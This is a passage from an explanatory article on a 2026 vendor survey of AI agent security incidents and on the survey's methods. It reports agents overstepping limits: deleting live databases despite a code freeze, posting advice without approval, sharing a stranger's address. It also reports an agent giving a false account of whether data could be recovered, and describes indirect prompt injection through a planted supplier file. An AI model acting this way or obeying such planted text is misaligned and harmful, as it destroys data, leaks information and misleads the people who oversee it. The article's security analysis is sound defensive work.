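# Gravitee's November 2026 survey on AI agent security incidents

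## What did Gravitee report in November 2026?

Gravitee (2026) reported on 9 November that 52% of 900 senior technology leaders surveyed in the United States and the United Kingdom in October said their organisation had had a security or privacy incident involving an AI agent in the past year. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as reading files or changing records, with little or no human approval. Gravitee, which sells software for managing such agents, released the results as the third wave of its State of AI Agent Security research.

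In the body of the release, the incident figure comes at the end of the second paragraph, after numbers on how many agents organisations run and how few of those agents have an owner. The press put it first. DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) appeared a day later and opens by stating that more than half of organisations have experienced an incident. Rounding 52% down to half in the headline is harmless, but the other changes matter more. The headline refers to reports by firms, whereas Gravitee counted people who answered about their employers (respondents "indicate" they have had an incident), and some of those employers are government bodies. The headline also omits privacy, which Gravitee's figure covers alongside security. DIGIT gives the exact percentage and the sample further down.

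Gravitee reported incident rates of 66% in financial services and 63% in healthcare, where the incidents included exposed patient data. The release gives no rates for the other four sectors surveyed (government, telecommunications, manufacturing, and travel and transport), but their combined rate must be below the overall 52%.

### What makes software an agent

Most people know AI models as chatbots, which answer a question with text and leave any further action to the person. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for developers, describes an agent as a system with instructions, limits on what it should do, and access to tools for acting on the user's behalf. A system that only answers questions does not qualify.

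Cyber security agencies from five countries use a similar definition in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which they wrote jointly. It describes an agent system as a language model combined with outside tools, outside data, a memory and some means of planning. People set the goal and the conditions that start the system, which then runs without continuous human intervention. The goal can be quite loose, as in one of the agencies' examples, "minimise downtime for this server", which leaves the choice of steps to the software.

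That freedom separates agents from older automation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that companies have automated work with code for well over a decade. They expect the scale and range of automated actions to grow enormously once the software can make its own decisions.

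The Australian online retailer Kogan's first customer-service bot followed fixed rules and resolved about 6% of enquiries, according to iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service*. Kogan then rebuilt the bot as an agent. Roughly 60% of incoming requests ask "where is my order?", and the agent answers them by taking the order's status directly from the company's business records. Kogan also sees returns and warranty claims as strong uses for the agent.

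### How an agent gets into company systems

An agent reaches those records through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program will accept from another, with a fixed format for requests and responses. An API lets two applications exchange information without the developer of one having to understand how the other works, as SiliconANGLE explained in *Gravitee raises $60M to help developers tame API complexity* (2025). For example, a ride-hailing app uses an API to get its map from a mapping company's computers.

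Companies built most of their APIs for human developers, but agents are now calling them too. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reported on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, a company that makes API software. A quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in live use, but only 13.2% said their APIs were ready for it.

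Before a company's system answers an agent's request, it has to check whether the agent is allowed to make it. The agent presents a credential, a secret such as a key or token that lets software into a system. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a server issues a token that represents a limited set of permissions. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which agents find and use outside tools, relies on OAuth for this check.

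The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations never change them, protect them poorly or share them among several agents. Pogorelec writes that three in ten of Postman's respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as other programs, which makes an agent look like any other script on the network. If the agent tries to access data it should not have, the company has no separate account to shut off.

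### A refund from start to finish

Refunds are an ordinary job for an agent. Amazon Web Services has added agents that process them to its customer-service software, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Researchers have also built simulated shops to test such agents, and these show the individual steps in a refund. One of these tests, *τ-bench* (2024), includes a database of users, products and orders, and a list of APIs that a model can use to access it. *τ²-Bench* (2025) includes a written policy for the shop's agent.

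Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent's software passes this message to the model, together with the shop's policy and the list of APIs. The model then produces a request in a set format, with the name of an API, `find_user_id_by_email`, and the email address to look up. The model can't access the database directly, so the software sends the request to the shop's system with the agent's credential attached. The system accepts the credential and returns the customer's account number, which the software adds to the model's input text. A second request, `get_order_details`, fetches the order in the same way.

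The policy requires the agent to confirm who the customer is, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. The agent may serve only one customer per conversation and make only one API call at a time. Before any step that changes the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. The model then produces the request that registers the return and directs the refund to a payment method. The shop's system checks the credential again and makes the change. No shop employee sees the case unless the customer asks for something the agent can't do, in which case the agent calls `transfer_to_human_agents`.

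The agent only had to read information for every request before the last one. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which update a record or send a message. Its third category is agents that serve as tools for other agents, such as a refund agent. The customer with the kettle may therefore be writing to one agent while another issues the refund.

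The requirement to get the customer's agreement is a sentence in the model's instructions, and models do not always follow their instructions. The credential works for every request within its permissions, whether or not the customer agreed. An outsider can also exploit this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent to which an organisation has added another supplier's scheduling component, with broad access and no thorough review. An attacker who takes over that component uses the agent's standing permissions to reach customer accounts, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

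### The company behind the survey

Gravitee worked on APIs before it worked on AI agents. It began in Lille, France, in 2014 or 2015, depending on the account, when a handful of developers built an open-source API gateway, a program that controls who can call a company's APIs. VentureBeat's 2021 profile, *Open source API management platform Gravitee raises $11M*, describes founders who had worked with French retailers and found the existing products expensive and inflexible. It does not mention AI agents. Rory Blundell, now the chief executive, joined in 2020.

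Gravitee has grown a good deal since. It raised $60 million in May 2025, bringing its total funding to more than $125 million, SiliconANGLE reported. At the time, it had around 130 employees, $22 million in annual recurring revenue, and customers including Michelin and Roche. Its core software is still free, and it makes money from paid services on top.

Gravitee's move into agents is recent, and its description of itself changed over the course of 2026. In a February 2026 release, Gravitee (2026) still called itself "the open-source leader in Agentic API and event management". In June it launched Gamma, a product that Blundell (2026), in *The Platform to Trust Your Agents*, presented as the most significant release in the company's history. By November Gravitee called itself "the AI agent management platform".

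Gamma applies the idea of the API gateway to agents. *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how an agent's calls to models, tools and other agents all pass through one gateway, which enforces the customer's rules on what each agent may do. Gamma also gives agents their own identities and keeps an audit trail of their activity. Gravitee's survey covers much the same things. An organisation that reports no separate identities for its agents, or no way to trace their actions, is reporting a problem that Gravitee sells a product to fix. The answers may still be accurate, but Gravitee had a commercial interest in the subject of the survey and wrote the release that presents the results.

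### What Gravitee argues

Gravitee argues that organisations are adding agents faster than the means to govern them. The share of respondents whose organisations run more than 150 agents rose from 7% in April 2026 to 16% in October. Over the same six months, the share of agents that organisations monitor and secure rose only from 56% to 57%, and the share of respondents who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%. Fewer than one in ten organisations have a named person who is formally accountable for what their agents do. In the release, Blundell calls this "an accountability gap" rather than a technology gap. Linus Håkansson, the chief product and technology officer, recommends managing an agent like any employee with access to sensitive systems.

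Blundell's contrast is too sharp for the survey behind it, because several of the controls that Gravitee measured are technical. The release covers these:

- **Agent identity:** a separate account for one agent, so that its access and actions can be told apart from everyone else's.
- **Monitoring:** whether anyone watches and secures the agent while it runs.
- **Policy enforcement:** a technical check that blocks an agent's action when a rule forbids it.
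- **Traceability:** the ability to reconstruct afterwards what an agent did and on whose instruction.
- **Revocation:** withdrawing an agent's access to the systems it uses, which only 6% can do within an hour.
- **Accountability:** a named person who answers for the agent, and clear responsibility along a delegation chain, a series of agents in which each passes work to the next.

In the shop with the broken kettle, an agent identity would show which agent issued the refund. Policy enforcement could stop a payment above a set limit even if the model failed to follow its instructions. With good traceability, the shop could find the customer's message and the approval a month later. If the agent began to refund orders that nobody had returned, revocation would cut off its access to the payment system while the accountable person worked out what had gone wrong.

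## What counts as an AI agent security incident?

Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), the November release behind the 52% figure, does not define "incident". It refers to "an agent-related security or privacy incident" and gives one example, exposed patient data. If the questionnaire had no definition either, each of the 900 respondents had to decide what to count.

Gravitee's earlier publicity is a little more specific. In a February 2026 release, Gravitee wrote that agents had exposed confidential data, acted on outdated or incomplete information, and deleted databases without permission. Most people would call exposed data a security or privacy incident. But a deleted database may be an accident, and an agent that quotes last year's returns policy to a customer has acted on outdated information without endangering anyone's data. Gravitee also warns in the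 release of agents that "go rogue", and includes incorrect decisions among the examples. Any organisation that runs agents for a year will very likely see some incorrect decisions.

Another figure in the November release suggests that respondents may have used the word "incident" loosely. Gravitee reports that 58% have had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, but only 52% had an incident in the past year. The release gives no time limit for the 58%, so older incidents could explain the difference. Otherwise, some respondents must have reported an incident in one answer and denied it in the other.

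A security failure occurs when a person or program can do something in an organisation's systems that the organisation should have prevented. A privacy failure occurs when personal data reach someone who should not have them. Many agent failures are plain errors that fit neither definition, and the same cause can produce any of the three.

### Mistakes with access the agent needs

Suppose the customer's broken kettle is the cheaper of two they bought from the shop. The refund agent's credential rightly permits refunds, but the agent calls `get_order_details` for the expensive kettle and proposes to refund that order. The customer says yes without reading closely, and the shop pays out too much.

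Every request in that sequence looks normal in the shop's records, so no alarm goes off. The shop finds out only if somebody compares the refunds with the kettles that came back. This is a plain error that a human clerk could have made. If the agent had looked up the wrong customer and read out a stranger's address, it would have been a privacy failure. Sataua (2026) reported a similar case in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*: Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge.

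Some errors stay hidden because the agent's output looks right. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data security company Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents and verified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them (55%). Cyera describes agents that made up records which then passed as real data, and agents that undid people's work without alerting anyone. Public reports probably undercount such errors, since organisations can't report what they haven't noticed and have little reason to publicise mistakes such as a wrong refund.

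In March 2026 a mistake by an agent at Meta had larger consequences. The Information first reported that a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse another employee's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted a flawed answer there without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could access systems that held sensitive company and user data.

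Meta rated the event "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* mentions a security review afterwards. A Meta spokesperson told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public, so the known damage is the exposure itself.

On these accounts, the agent only posted a message, though several headlines called it rogue. It needed no access to the sensitive data. Down (2026) makes clear in *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* that an engineer took the actions that exposed the data, and a colleague could have posted the same bad advice. The result was still a security failure, because people gained access they should not have had. It was arguably a privacy failure too, even if nobody looked at the user data.

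### More access than the task needs

Suppose the shop's developers save time by giving the refund agent an administrator's credential, which also permits deletions. This causes no problems for months. Then a duplicate order blocks a return, and the agent sends a request to delete the duplicate but gives the wrong order number. Because the credential permits deletions, the system accepts the request and deletes a genuine order. With a narrower credential, the system would have rejected the request and returned an error message.

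The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey of IT and security leaders, 94% were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% granted them access on this principle. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some of them rarely or never reviewed. Cequence sells protection for agents and APIs, so it has an interest in these results, much as Gravitee has in its own. The gap between the two figures is still informative because the same people gave both answers.

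An organisation usually notices quickly when an agent deletes something, because a page stops loading or staff can't find their records. It is much harder to notice when an agent reads more than it needs. If an agent opens salary files while looking for an invoice, the only trace is a line in a log. Both are security failures even without an attacker, because the organisation could have limited what the agent could do and didn't. Opening the salary files is also a privacy failure.

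The best-known deletion happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

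Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, accepted the blame in a post that NDTV reproduced, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a draft could no longer reach the real data. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out. Most of these fixes limit what the agent can do or make damage easier to undo, and none relies on the model following instructions more reliably, which suggests that Replit saw excess access as a large part of the problem.

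The agent's explanation attracted more attention. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced an apology that attributed the deletion to panic and admitted to ignoring instructions. The apology is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates an account of its own actions the same way it generates any other text, and this one had just given Lemkin a wrong answer about recovering the data. The deletion and the freeze are better established, because Lemkin documented the experiment as it happened and Masad confirmed the main facts.

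Nine months later, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Customers lost reservations, and some rental firms could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car. Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems before building the safeguards to do it safely.

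Both cases fit a pattern. Among the 137 cases in its collection that involved real-world damage, Cyera counted 65 deletions of data or code. In almost all of those, a coding agent already had access to a command line or a code repository and could run destructive commands without waiting for a person to approve them.

### Instructions planted in text

An attacker can also get an agent to misuse its access. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts have authority. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that changes the model's behaviour, and may type it directly into a chat. Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a less visible variant, in which the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, document or email that the model later processes for someone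 else. A user who asks for a summary usually doesn't know about the attack.

Financiarul's Romanian business article *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei* describes a hypothetical purchasing case. An employee asks an agent to compare suppliers' offers. One supplier's file includes a request for the reader to collect the company's existing contracts, supposedly to check the offer's compatibility with them. The supplier has no authority over the contract archive, but the model may treat the request as part of the employee's task. If it does, it requests the contracts, and the archive checks the agent's credential.

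The outcome depends on that credential. If the agent can open only the uploaded offers, the requests fail. If it uses the account of an employee who can read the entire archive, it can retrieve all the contracts. An agent that can also send email could then pass them to the attacker. Financiarul points out that planted text can only exploit permissions the company has already granted. Reading files and sending email may each be reasonable permissions for the agent, but together they allow it to send data outside the company.

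The employee may notice nothing, because the comparison of offers arrives in the expected format. The planted passage may be in a comment or in text too faint to read, or it may be visible and look like an administrative note. Filters that block suspicious phrases offer limited protection, because the attacker can present the same request as an urgent check or a fix for an error. Later, someone might find an email to an unfamiliar address, or a burst of requests to an archive that the task never required.

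This is a security failure because an outsider has steered a program inside the company. It is also a privacy failure if the contracts contain personal data. Even without stealing anything, an attacker could use the planted text to make the agent recommend the worst offer or leave an unfavourable clause out of its summary. To the company, this would look the same as an ordinary error. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents.

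### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals an agent's credential can use it without going through the agent. For example, a developer might leave the refund agent's key in a file that outsiders can read. An attacker could then copy the key and send requests directly to the shop's API. The shop's system would accept the key and return customer records or pay out refunds, whether or not the agent was running.

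Attackers can sometimes use prompt injection to get the credential from the agent itself, so the same incident involves both prompt injection and credential theft. *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a 2025 survey by the identity security company SailPoint. In that survey, 23% of organisations said that someone had tricked their agents into revealing credentials.

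Old projects are another source of risk. According to Cequence Security, organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of these had credentials for real systems that nobody revoked. An attacker who finds one of these credentials may go unnoticed, because a colleague is unlikely to be using the same account every day.

The shop would see valid requests at unusual hours or from unfamiliar computers, or activity by an agent it thought it had shut down. If several agents share the credential, the shop can't easily tell which activity is genuine. A few organisations, about 4% in the Cequence survey, first learned from a customer or partner that an agent had acted outside its scope.

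Credential theft is a security failure, and also a privacy failure if the thief reads personal data. It is less clearly an *agent* incident, because the model did not malfunction. One respondent might count it because the stolen key belonged to an agent, while another might classify it as ordinary credential theft.

### Incidents and hazards

The OECD has tried to settle the terms for AI in general. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be:

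- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not. A serious AI incident involves a more severe form of these harms, such as a death.

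This definition is broader than "security or privacy incident" in some ways and narrower in another. It requires no attacker or leak, counts financial and reputational harm to organisations as damage to property, and sets no minimum for the harm. Read literally, it makes the overpaid kettle refund an AI incident, although few security chiefs would report it. The Replit deletion also counts, at least while the data were missing, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists it under *SaaStr*. Prompt injection counts whenever it does harm, because "use" includes deliberate misuse. However, a serious security weakness that has not yet caused harm is classed as a hazard rather than an incident.

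Whether the exposure at Meta counts as an incident can depend on the definition. Under Meta's own severity scale, it was a grave incident because employees could reach data they had no right to see. The OECD definition requires harm, so the two hours of open access were an incident if the exposure itself breached people's rights or the laws that protect them. If harm begins only when someone reads or misuses the data, and Meta is right that nobody did, the exposure was a hazard.

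*Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), from the OECD's monitor, takes the second view. It labels the case an incident and treats the exposure as a direct harm to privacy and security. However, an AI system wrote that reasoning, and the page carries a warning not to report it as the OECD's official view.

The monitor's labels are not very consistent either. 01net and the Eagle-Tribune both ran an article about the SailPoint survey under the same headline. OECD lists the 01net version as an incident, reasoning that agents had already revealed credentials and taken unintended actions, but lists the Eagle-Tribune version as a hazard, saying that no harm had yet occurred. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* covers an article reporting that 32% of organisations had suffered API-related breaches. OECD labels it a hazard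 because the article described no specific AI incident.

One sentence telling respondents whether to include events that caused no harm would have made Gravitee's survey answers easier to interpret. But a formal definition would not have removed all the doubt from its figure. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* says the organisation spent more than 18 months deliberating over its definitions and intentionally left countries room to decide which events to cover.

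### Confirmed, suspected and near-miss

An incident is confirmed when the organisation has evidence that it happened and that an agent was involved. It is suspected when there are signs of an incident but nobody has established the facts. Suppose a customer complains that a stranger knows what she ordered last month. The refund agent could have told him, or he could have seen the parcel. The shop can check if it kept full records of the agent's conversations, but otherwise it may never find out. According to Gravitee, only one in eight organisations can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago, so many suspected incidents will probably stay unresolved.

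Gravitee's February figure of 88% covered organisations that had "experienced or suspected" an incident, which matters for any comparison with the November survey. Six weeks after publishing that figure, Gravitee dropped "suspected" in *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), which said that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" one.

A near-miss is an unwanted agent action that someone or something catches before it does harm. For example, a refund limit in the shop's payment system might block an agent's attempt to send a customer £4,000 for a £40 kettle. The shop can be certain that this happened, so a near-miss can be fully confirmed, but it causes no harm. Perset and Aranda therefore class near-misses as hazards. Replit's deletion was not a near-miss, because the database was gone until Lemkin restored it.

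Counting near-misses can more than double a survey's incident rate. In a Cequence Security survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. That total is made up of 29% where the action had a measurable effect on the business, such as exposed data or lost money, and 36% that caught it in time.

Gravitee's November release refers to incidents that respondents have "had", which seems to exclude suspicions, but it gives no rule for near-misses. The head of technology at the kettle shop could count the blocked £4,000 refund as an incident because an agent attempted an improper payment, or leave it out because the limit worked and the shop lost nothing.

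## How was the survey done, and what can its numbers support?

The research agency Opinion Matters did the fieldwork for Gravitee's October survey. Of the 900 respondents, 600 worked at organisations in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom. Gravitee gives these details in a four-sentence note at the end of the November release. The release does not give:

- the wording of the questions or the answers on offer
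- any screening questions, which decide who may take part
- the size of the organisations, or the respondents' exact jobs
- how Opinion Matters recruited the respondents, and whether it paid them
- whether anyone weighted the answers, which means counting some more heavily than others to match a wider population
- the number of respondents in each sector

Gravitee was more specific about the first wave, in December 2025. In its March release on healthcare, it listed the respondents' jobs (chief information and technology officers, vice-presidents of engineering, and heads of platform or API management) and said it had surveyed only banks and other firms with at least 250 staff. The October survey may have used the same criteria, but it also covered government bodies.

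*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), asks researchers to publish the exact questions, the rules on who could take part, the method of recruitment, any payment, the weighting and the checks on data quality when they release their results. Researchers who did no weighting or checking have to state that too. They should supply the size of any subgroup within 30 days of a request. AAPOR's members wrote the code for themselves but expect other survey researchers to follow it. Gravitee's note meets the code on the sponsor, the pollster, the dates and the total number of respondents, but does not meet it on most of the rest.

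### The margin of error

Any survey of 900 people can miss the true figure through the luck of who ends up in it. If Opinion Matters had drawn its 900 respondents at random from a complete list of senior technology leaders in the six sectors, a standard formula would give the likely size of that error:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{900}} \approx 0.033$$

Here 0.52 is the share who reported an incident and 0.48 the share who did not. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if someone repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 samples would give a result within 3.3 percentage points of the true share. The result is therefore compatible with a true share of about 49% to 55%, so even on this generous assumption, Gravitee's claim of "over half" could be wrong by a small margin.

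The margins of error for single sectors are wider because each sector had fewer respondents. If the six sectors had 150 respondents each, the 66% for financial services would have a margin of about 7.6 points, and the 63% for healthcare about 7.7. Gravitee writes that financial services had "the most incidents", but the three-point gap between the two sectors is well within the margin on their difference, which is nearly 11 points, so we can't tell which is higher.

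The contrast with the remaining sectors is better supported. If respondents were split equally among the sectors, the other four would have to average about 46% for the overall figure to be 52%. That is 20 points below financial services and 17 below healthcare, and the margin of error on each gap is about 9 points. So if the sample were random, Gravitee could conclude that these two sectors report more incidents than the rest.

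The split was probably not exactly equal, though. Gravitee reports that 8.8% of public-sector respondents can fully reconstruct an agent's action, but 13 people out of 150 would be 8.7% and 14 would be 9.3%. Either the public-sector group was slightly larger or smaller than 150, or someone weighted the answers or left some out. The finding about government as a whole still seems to be based on about a dozen people.

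Weighting the responses by country could also change the headline figure. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives the estimates Gravitee used for the number of businesses with 250 or more staff: 77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK. About a tenth of these businesses are British, but a third of the survey's respondents were. If the incident rate were 56% among the Americans and 44% among the British, counting all 900 respondents equally would give 52%, while weighting the two countries by their number of businesses would give 55%.

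Such a correction makes the margin of error larger because the result then depends more on some respondents than on others. AAPOR's guidance on reporting precision (2016) gives a formula that would raise the margin in the example from 3.3 points to about 3.7. AAPOR also warns that the simple formula gives too small a margin for many, if not most, surveys, partly because many of the people researchers select never respond.

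### What changes with an opt-in panel

Opinion Matters probably did not choose its respondents at random. On its page *Quantitative & Qualitative*, the agency advertises its own online panels, including some for business audiences, alongside telephone and face-to-face interviews. If it used one of these panels for Gravitee, the sample was most likely opt-in, drawn from people who had signed up to answer surveys.

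The formula for the margin of error requires knowing how likely each technology leader was to be included in the survey, and with an opt-in panel nobody knows that. AAPOR therefore allows researchers to give a measure of precision for such a survey only if they explain and justify the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they should state that the sample was not random and that they are giving no such measure. Gravitee's release includes neither a margin of error nor such a statement. The 3.3 points are best treated as a minimum, the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect recruitment.

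A larger sample does not fix the problem. Bailey (2024), in *Polling at a Crossroads*, describes the bias that arises when people's willingness to respond depends on what the survey measures. If 45% of technology leaders work at an organisation that had an agent incident, and they are a third more likely than the others to take part, the survey will report about 52%, whether it has 900 respondents or 90,000. If people with an incident prefer not to discuss it, the survey will instead report less than 45%.

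In 2021, Pew Research Center tested the accuracy of opt-in samples by giving the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three came from panels that recruit by random sampling, and three were opt-in. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the answers with 28 benchmarks from official sources, such as the 2020 election vote count. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the randomly recruited samples by 2.6. With 5,000 people in a sample, chance alone would rarely produce an error above 1.4 points, so most of the opt-in error had other causes.

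Pew traced much of the error to people who made little effort to answer truthfully and usually said yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. If 8% of Gravitee's respondents had said yes regardless of the truth, the incident rate among the others would be about 48%. But Pew studied the general public, so its error rates may not apply to technology executives.

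Survey researchers also disagree about how much the type of sample matters. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, object that two of Pew's three opt-in samples drew on marketplaces that pool many panels, and that all three used only simple quotas. They add that even the most rigorous random surveys now get answers from only 2% to 3% of the people they invite, so they can be unrepresentative too. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, argue that random samples are consistently more accurate and that fraud rates of 15% to 30% are common in opt-in surveys.

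Both pairs have a commercial stake. Bilgen and Dutwin work for NORC, which runs a randomly recruited panel, while Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey. Enns and Marshall recommend asking how a pollster recruits people and how its past surveys compare with figures known from other sources, which is useful advice whichever side is right. Gravitee's release gives no information on either question. The second would be hard to answer anyway, because there is no official count of agent incidents to check a survey against, as there is with election results.

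Some respondents to online surveys may not be human. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed detection tests on seven platforms, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. A study by the survey company Prolific found far less of this. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Outside researchers have not been able to check Prolific's detection tool. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, considers poor answers from humans the bigger problem.

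In a survey of senior executives, the obvious risk is that people will lie about their jobs to qualify for payment. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, imagines someone who claims to enjoy skydiving, among many other hobbies, to get into a survey that pays 67 cents, and then names a favourite parachute brand that doesn't exist. Opinion Matters could have tested respondents in a similar way by asking about an invented agent platform. Gravitee's release doesn't mention any checks, so readers can't tell how many of the 900 "senior technology leaders" had to prove anything about their work.

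### Whom the 52% describes

Even if respondents answered honestly, the meaning of the 52% depends on how they were screened. If the survey screened out organisations that didn't run AI agents, the 52% would be a share of organisations that use agents in six sectors, rather than of all organisations. If only half of the organisations in those sectors used agents, the incident rate across all of them could be as low as 26%.

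One result suggests that the survey reached an unusual group. Some 97% of respondents told Gravitee that they run agents that call other agents, which is more advanced than running a single agent. In the Postman survey that Pogorelec covered the same month, only a quarter of organisations had agents calling their APIs in live use. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but a gap of more than 70 points still needs an explanation. Screening could account for part of it, as could a panel unusually keen on new technology.

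Respondents may also have read the question loosely. A company might have counted a trial that never went live, or an agent that passes customers to another supplier's chatbot. DIGIT reworded the finding as agents "capable of communicating with other agents", which is a much easier condition to meet, since an agent can have that ability without anyone using it. If respondents interpreted this question loosely, they may have been just as loose about what counts as an incident.

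The survey also measured what senior people believe about their organisations, and their colleagues may disagree. In a survey covered by ASIS International's *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts*, 65% of the most senior executives said their organisations had tools or processes to respond to prompt injection and to misuse that leaks data, compared with 35% of staff. The 900 respondents may also represent fewer than 900 organisations, because Gravitee's release does not rule out several people from the same company.

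Gravitee stretched its results further in February, when it announced that three million agents were in use at large US and UK businesses. According to CSO Online, Gravitee got this figure by multiplying the survey's average of 36.9 agents per business by the estimated 85,250 businesses with 250 or more staff. The calculation works only if the respondents' businesses are typical of all the others, including any that have no agents. The 52% figure shows only that about half of the senior technology leaders who answered, most or all of them at organisations that already use agents, reported something they considered an incident.

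### What a sponsor can influence

Gravitee has used its survey results to promote the controls it sells. In an April release, Gravitee (2026) launched a product called AI Gateway with a headline about three million "unchecked" agents, and cited an 88% incident rate from the first wave. In June, Gravitee's *More AI agents now work in the US economy* introduced the Gamma platform alongside a new survey of 750 technology executives. The November release promotes Gravitee's "Agent Accountability Framework" but does not launch a product. The framework's six principles (identity, sponsor, role, authority, oversight and recourse) closely match the gaps the survey reports.

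Blundell told CSO Online that the research started from a "working hypothesis" that businesses had not caught up with the governance of agents, and that the results validated it. A company that profits from one answer has a reason to ask questions likely to produce it, although most research starts from a hypothesis.

A sponsor can usually choose the topic, the people to survey and the timing, and can write or approve the questions. These choices can change a percentage greatly without anyone falsifying an answer. Asking about any "security or privacy incident" will produce a higher figure than asking about confirmed incidents that did harm. Asking only organisations that run agents will also raise the figure. The sponsor also decides which results to publicise. The November release, for example, compares four figures with their April values but gives no earlier figure for incidents.

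CSO Online put the share of agents without monitoring in the first wave at 53%, while Gravitee's April release put it at 47%. Someone seems to have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares when writing up the results. If CSO Online's figure is correct, Gravitee's error made the problem look smaller, against its commercial interest.

Gravitee had much less control over the individual answers, because Opinion Matters did the fieldwork. The agency is a separate business with other clients, although its *Who we are* page advertises expertise in PR and marketing as well as research. Gravitee also named the agency, the dates and the sample size, which gives outsiders enough to start asking questions. Dismissing the figures just because a vendor paid for them would be unfair.

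An outside pollster can still collect bad data, and the client may be unable to check it. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* concerns a survey that appeared to show more young people going to church in Britain. YouGov later identified fraudulent respondents in the survey. According to a passage that Langer quotes, there were enough of them to change the key result by a few points. The Bible Society had asked about the method but had no access to YouGov's fraud-detection tools.

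Other sponsors have been more open about their role. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in 2025 for Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agent identities. The Alliance states that Strata paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. In its release, Gravitee credits Opinion Matters only with the fieldwork, so it is unclear who wrote the questions and who analysed the answers.

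## Is the true share higher or lower than 52%?

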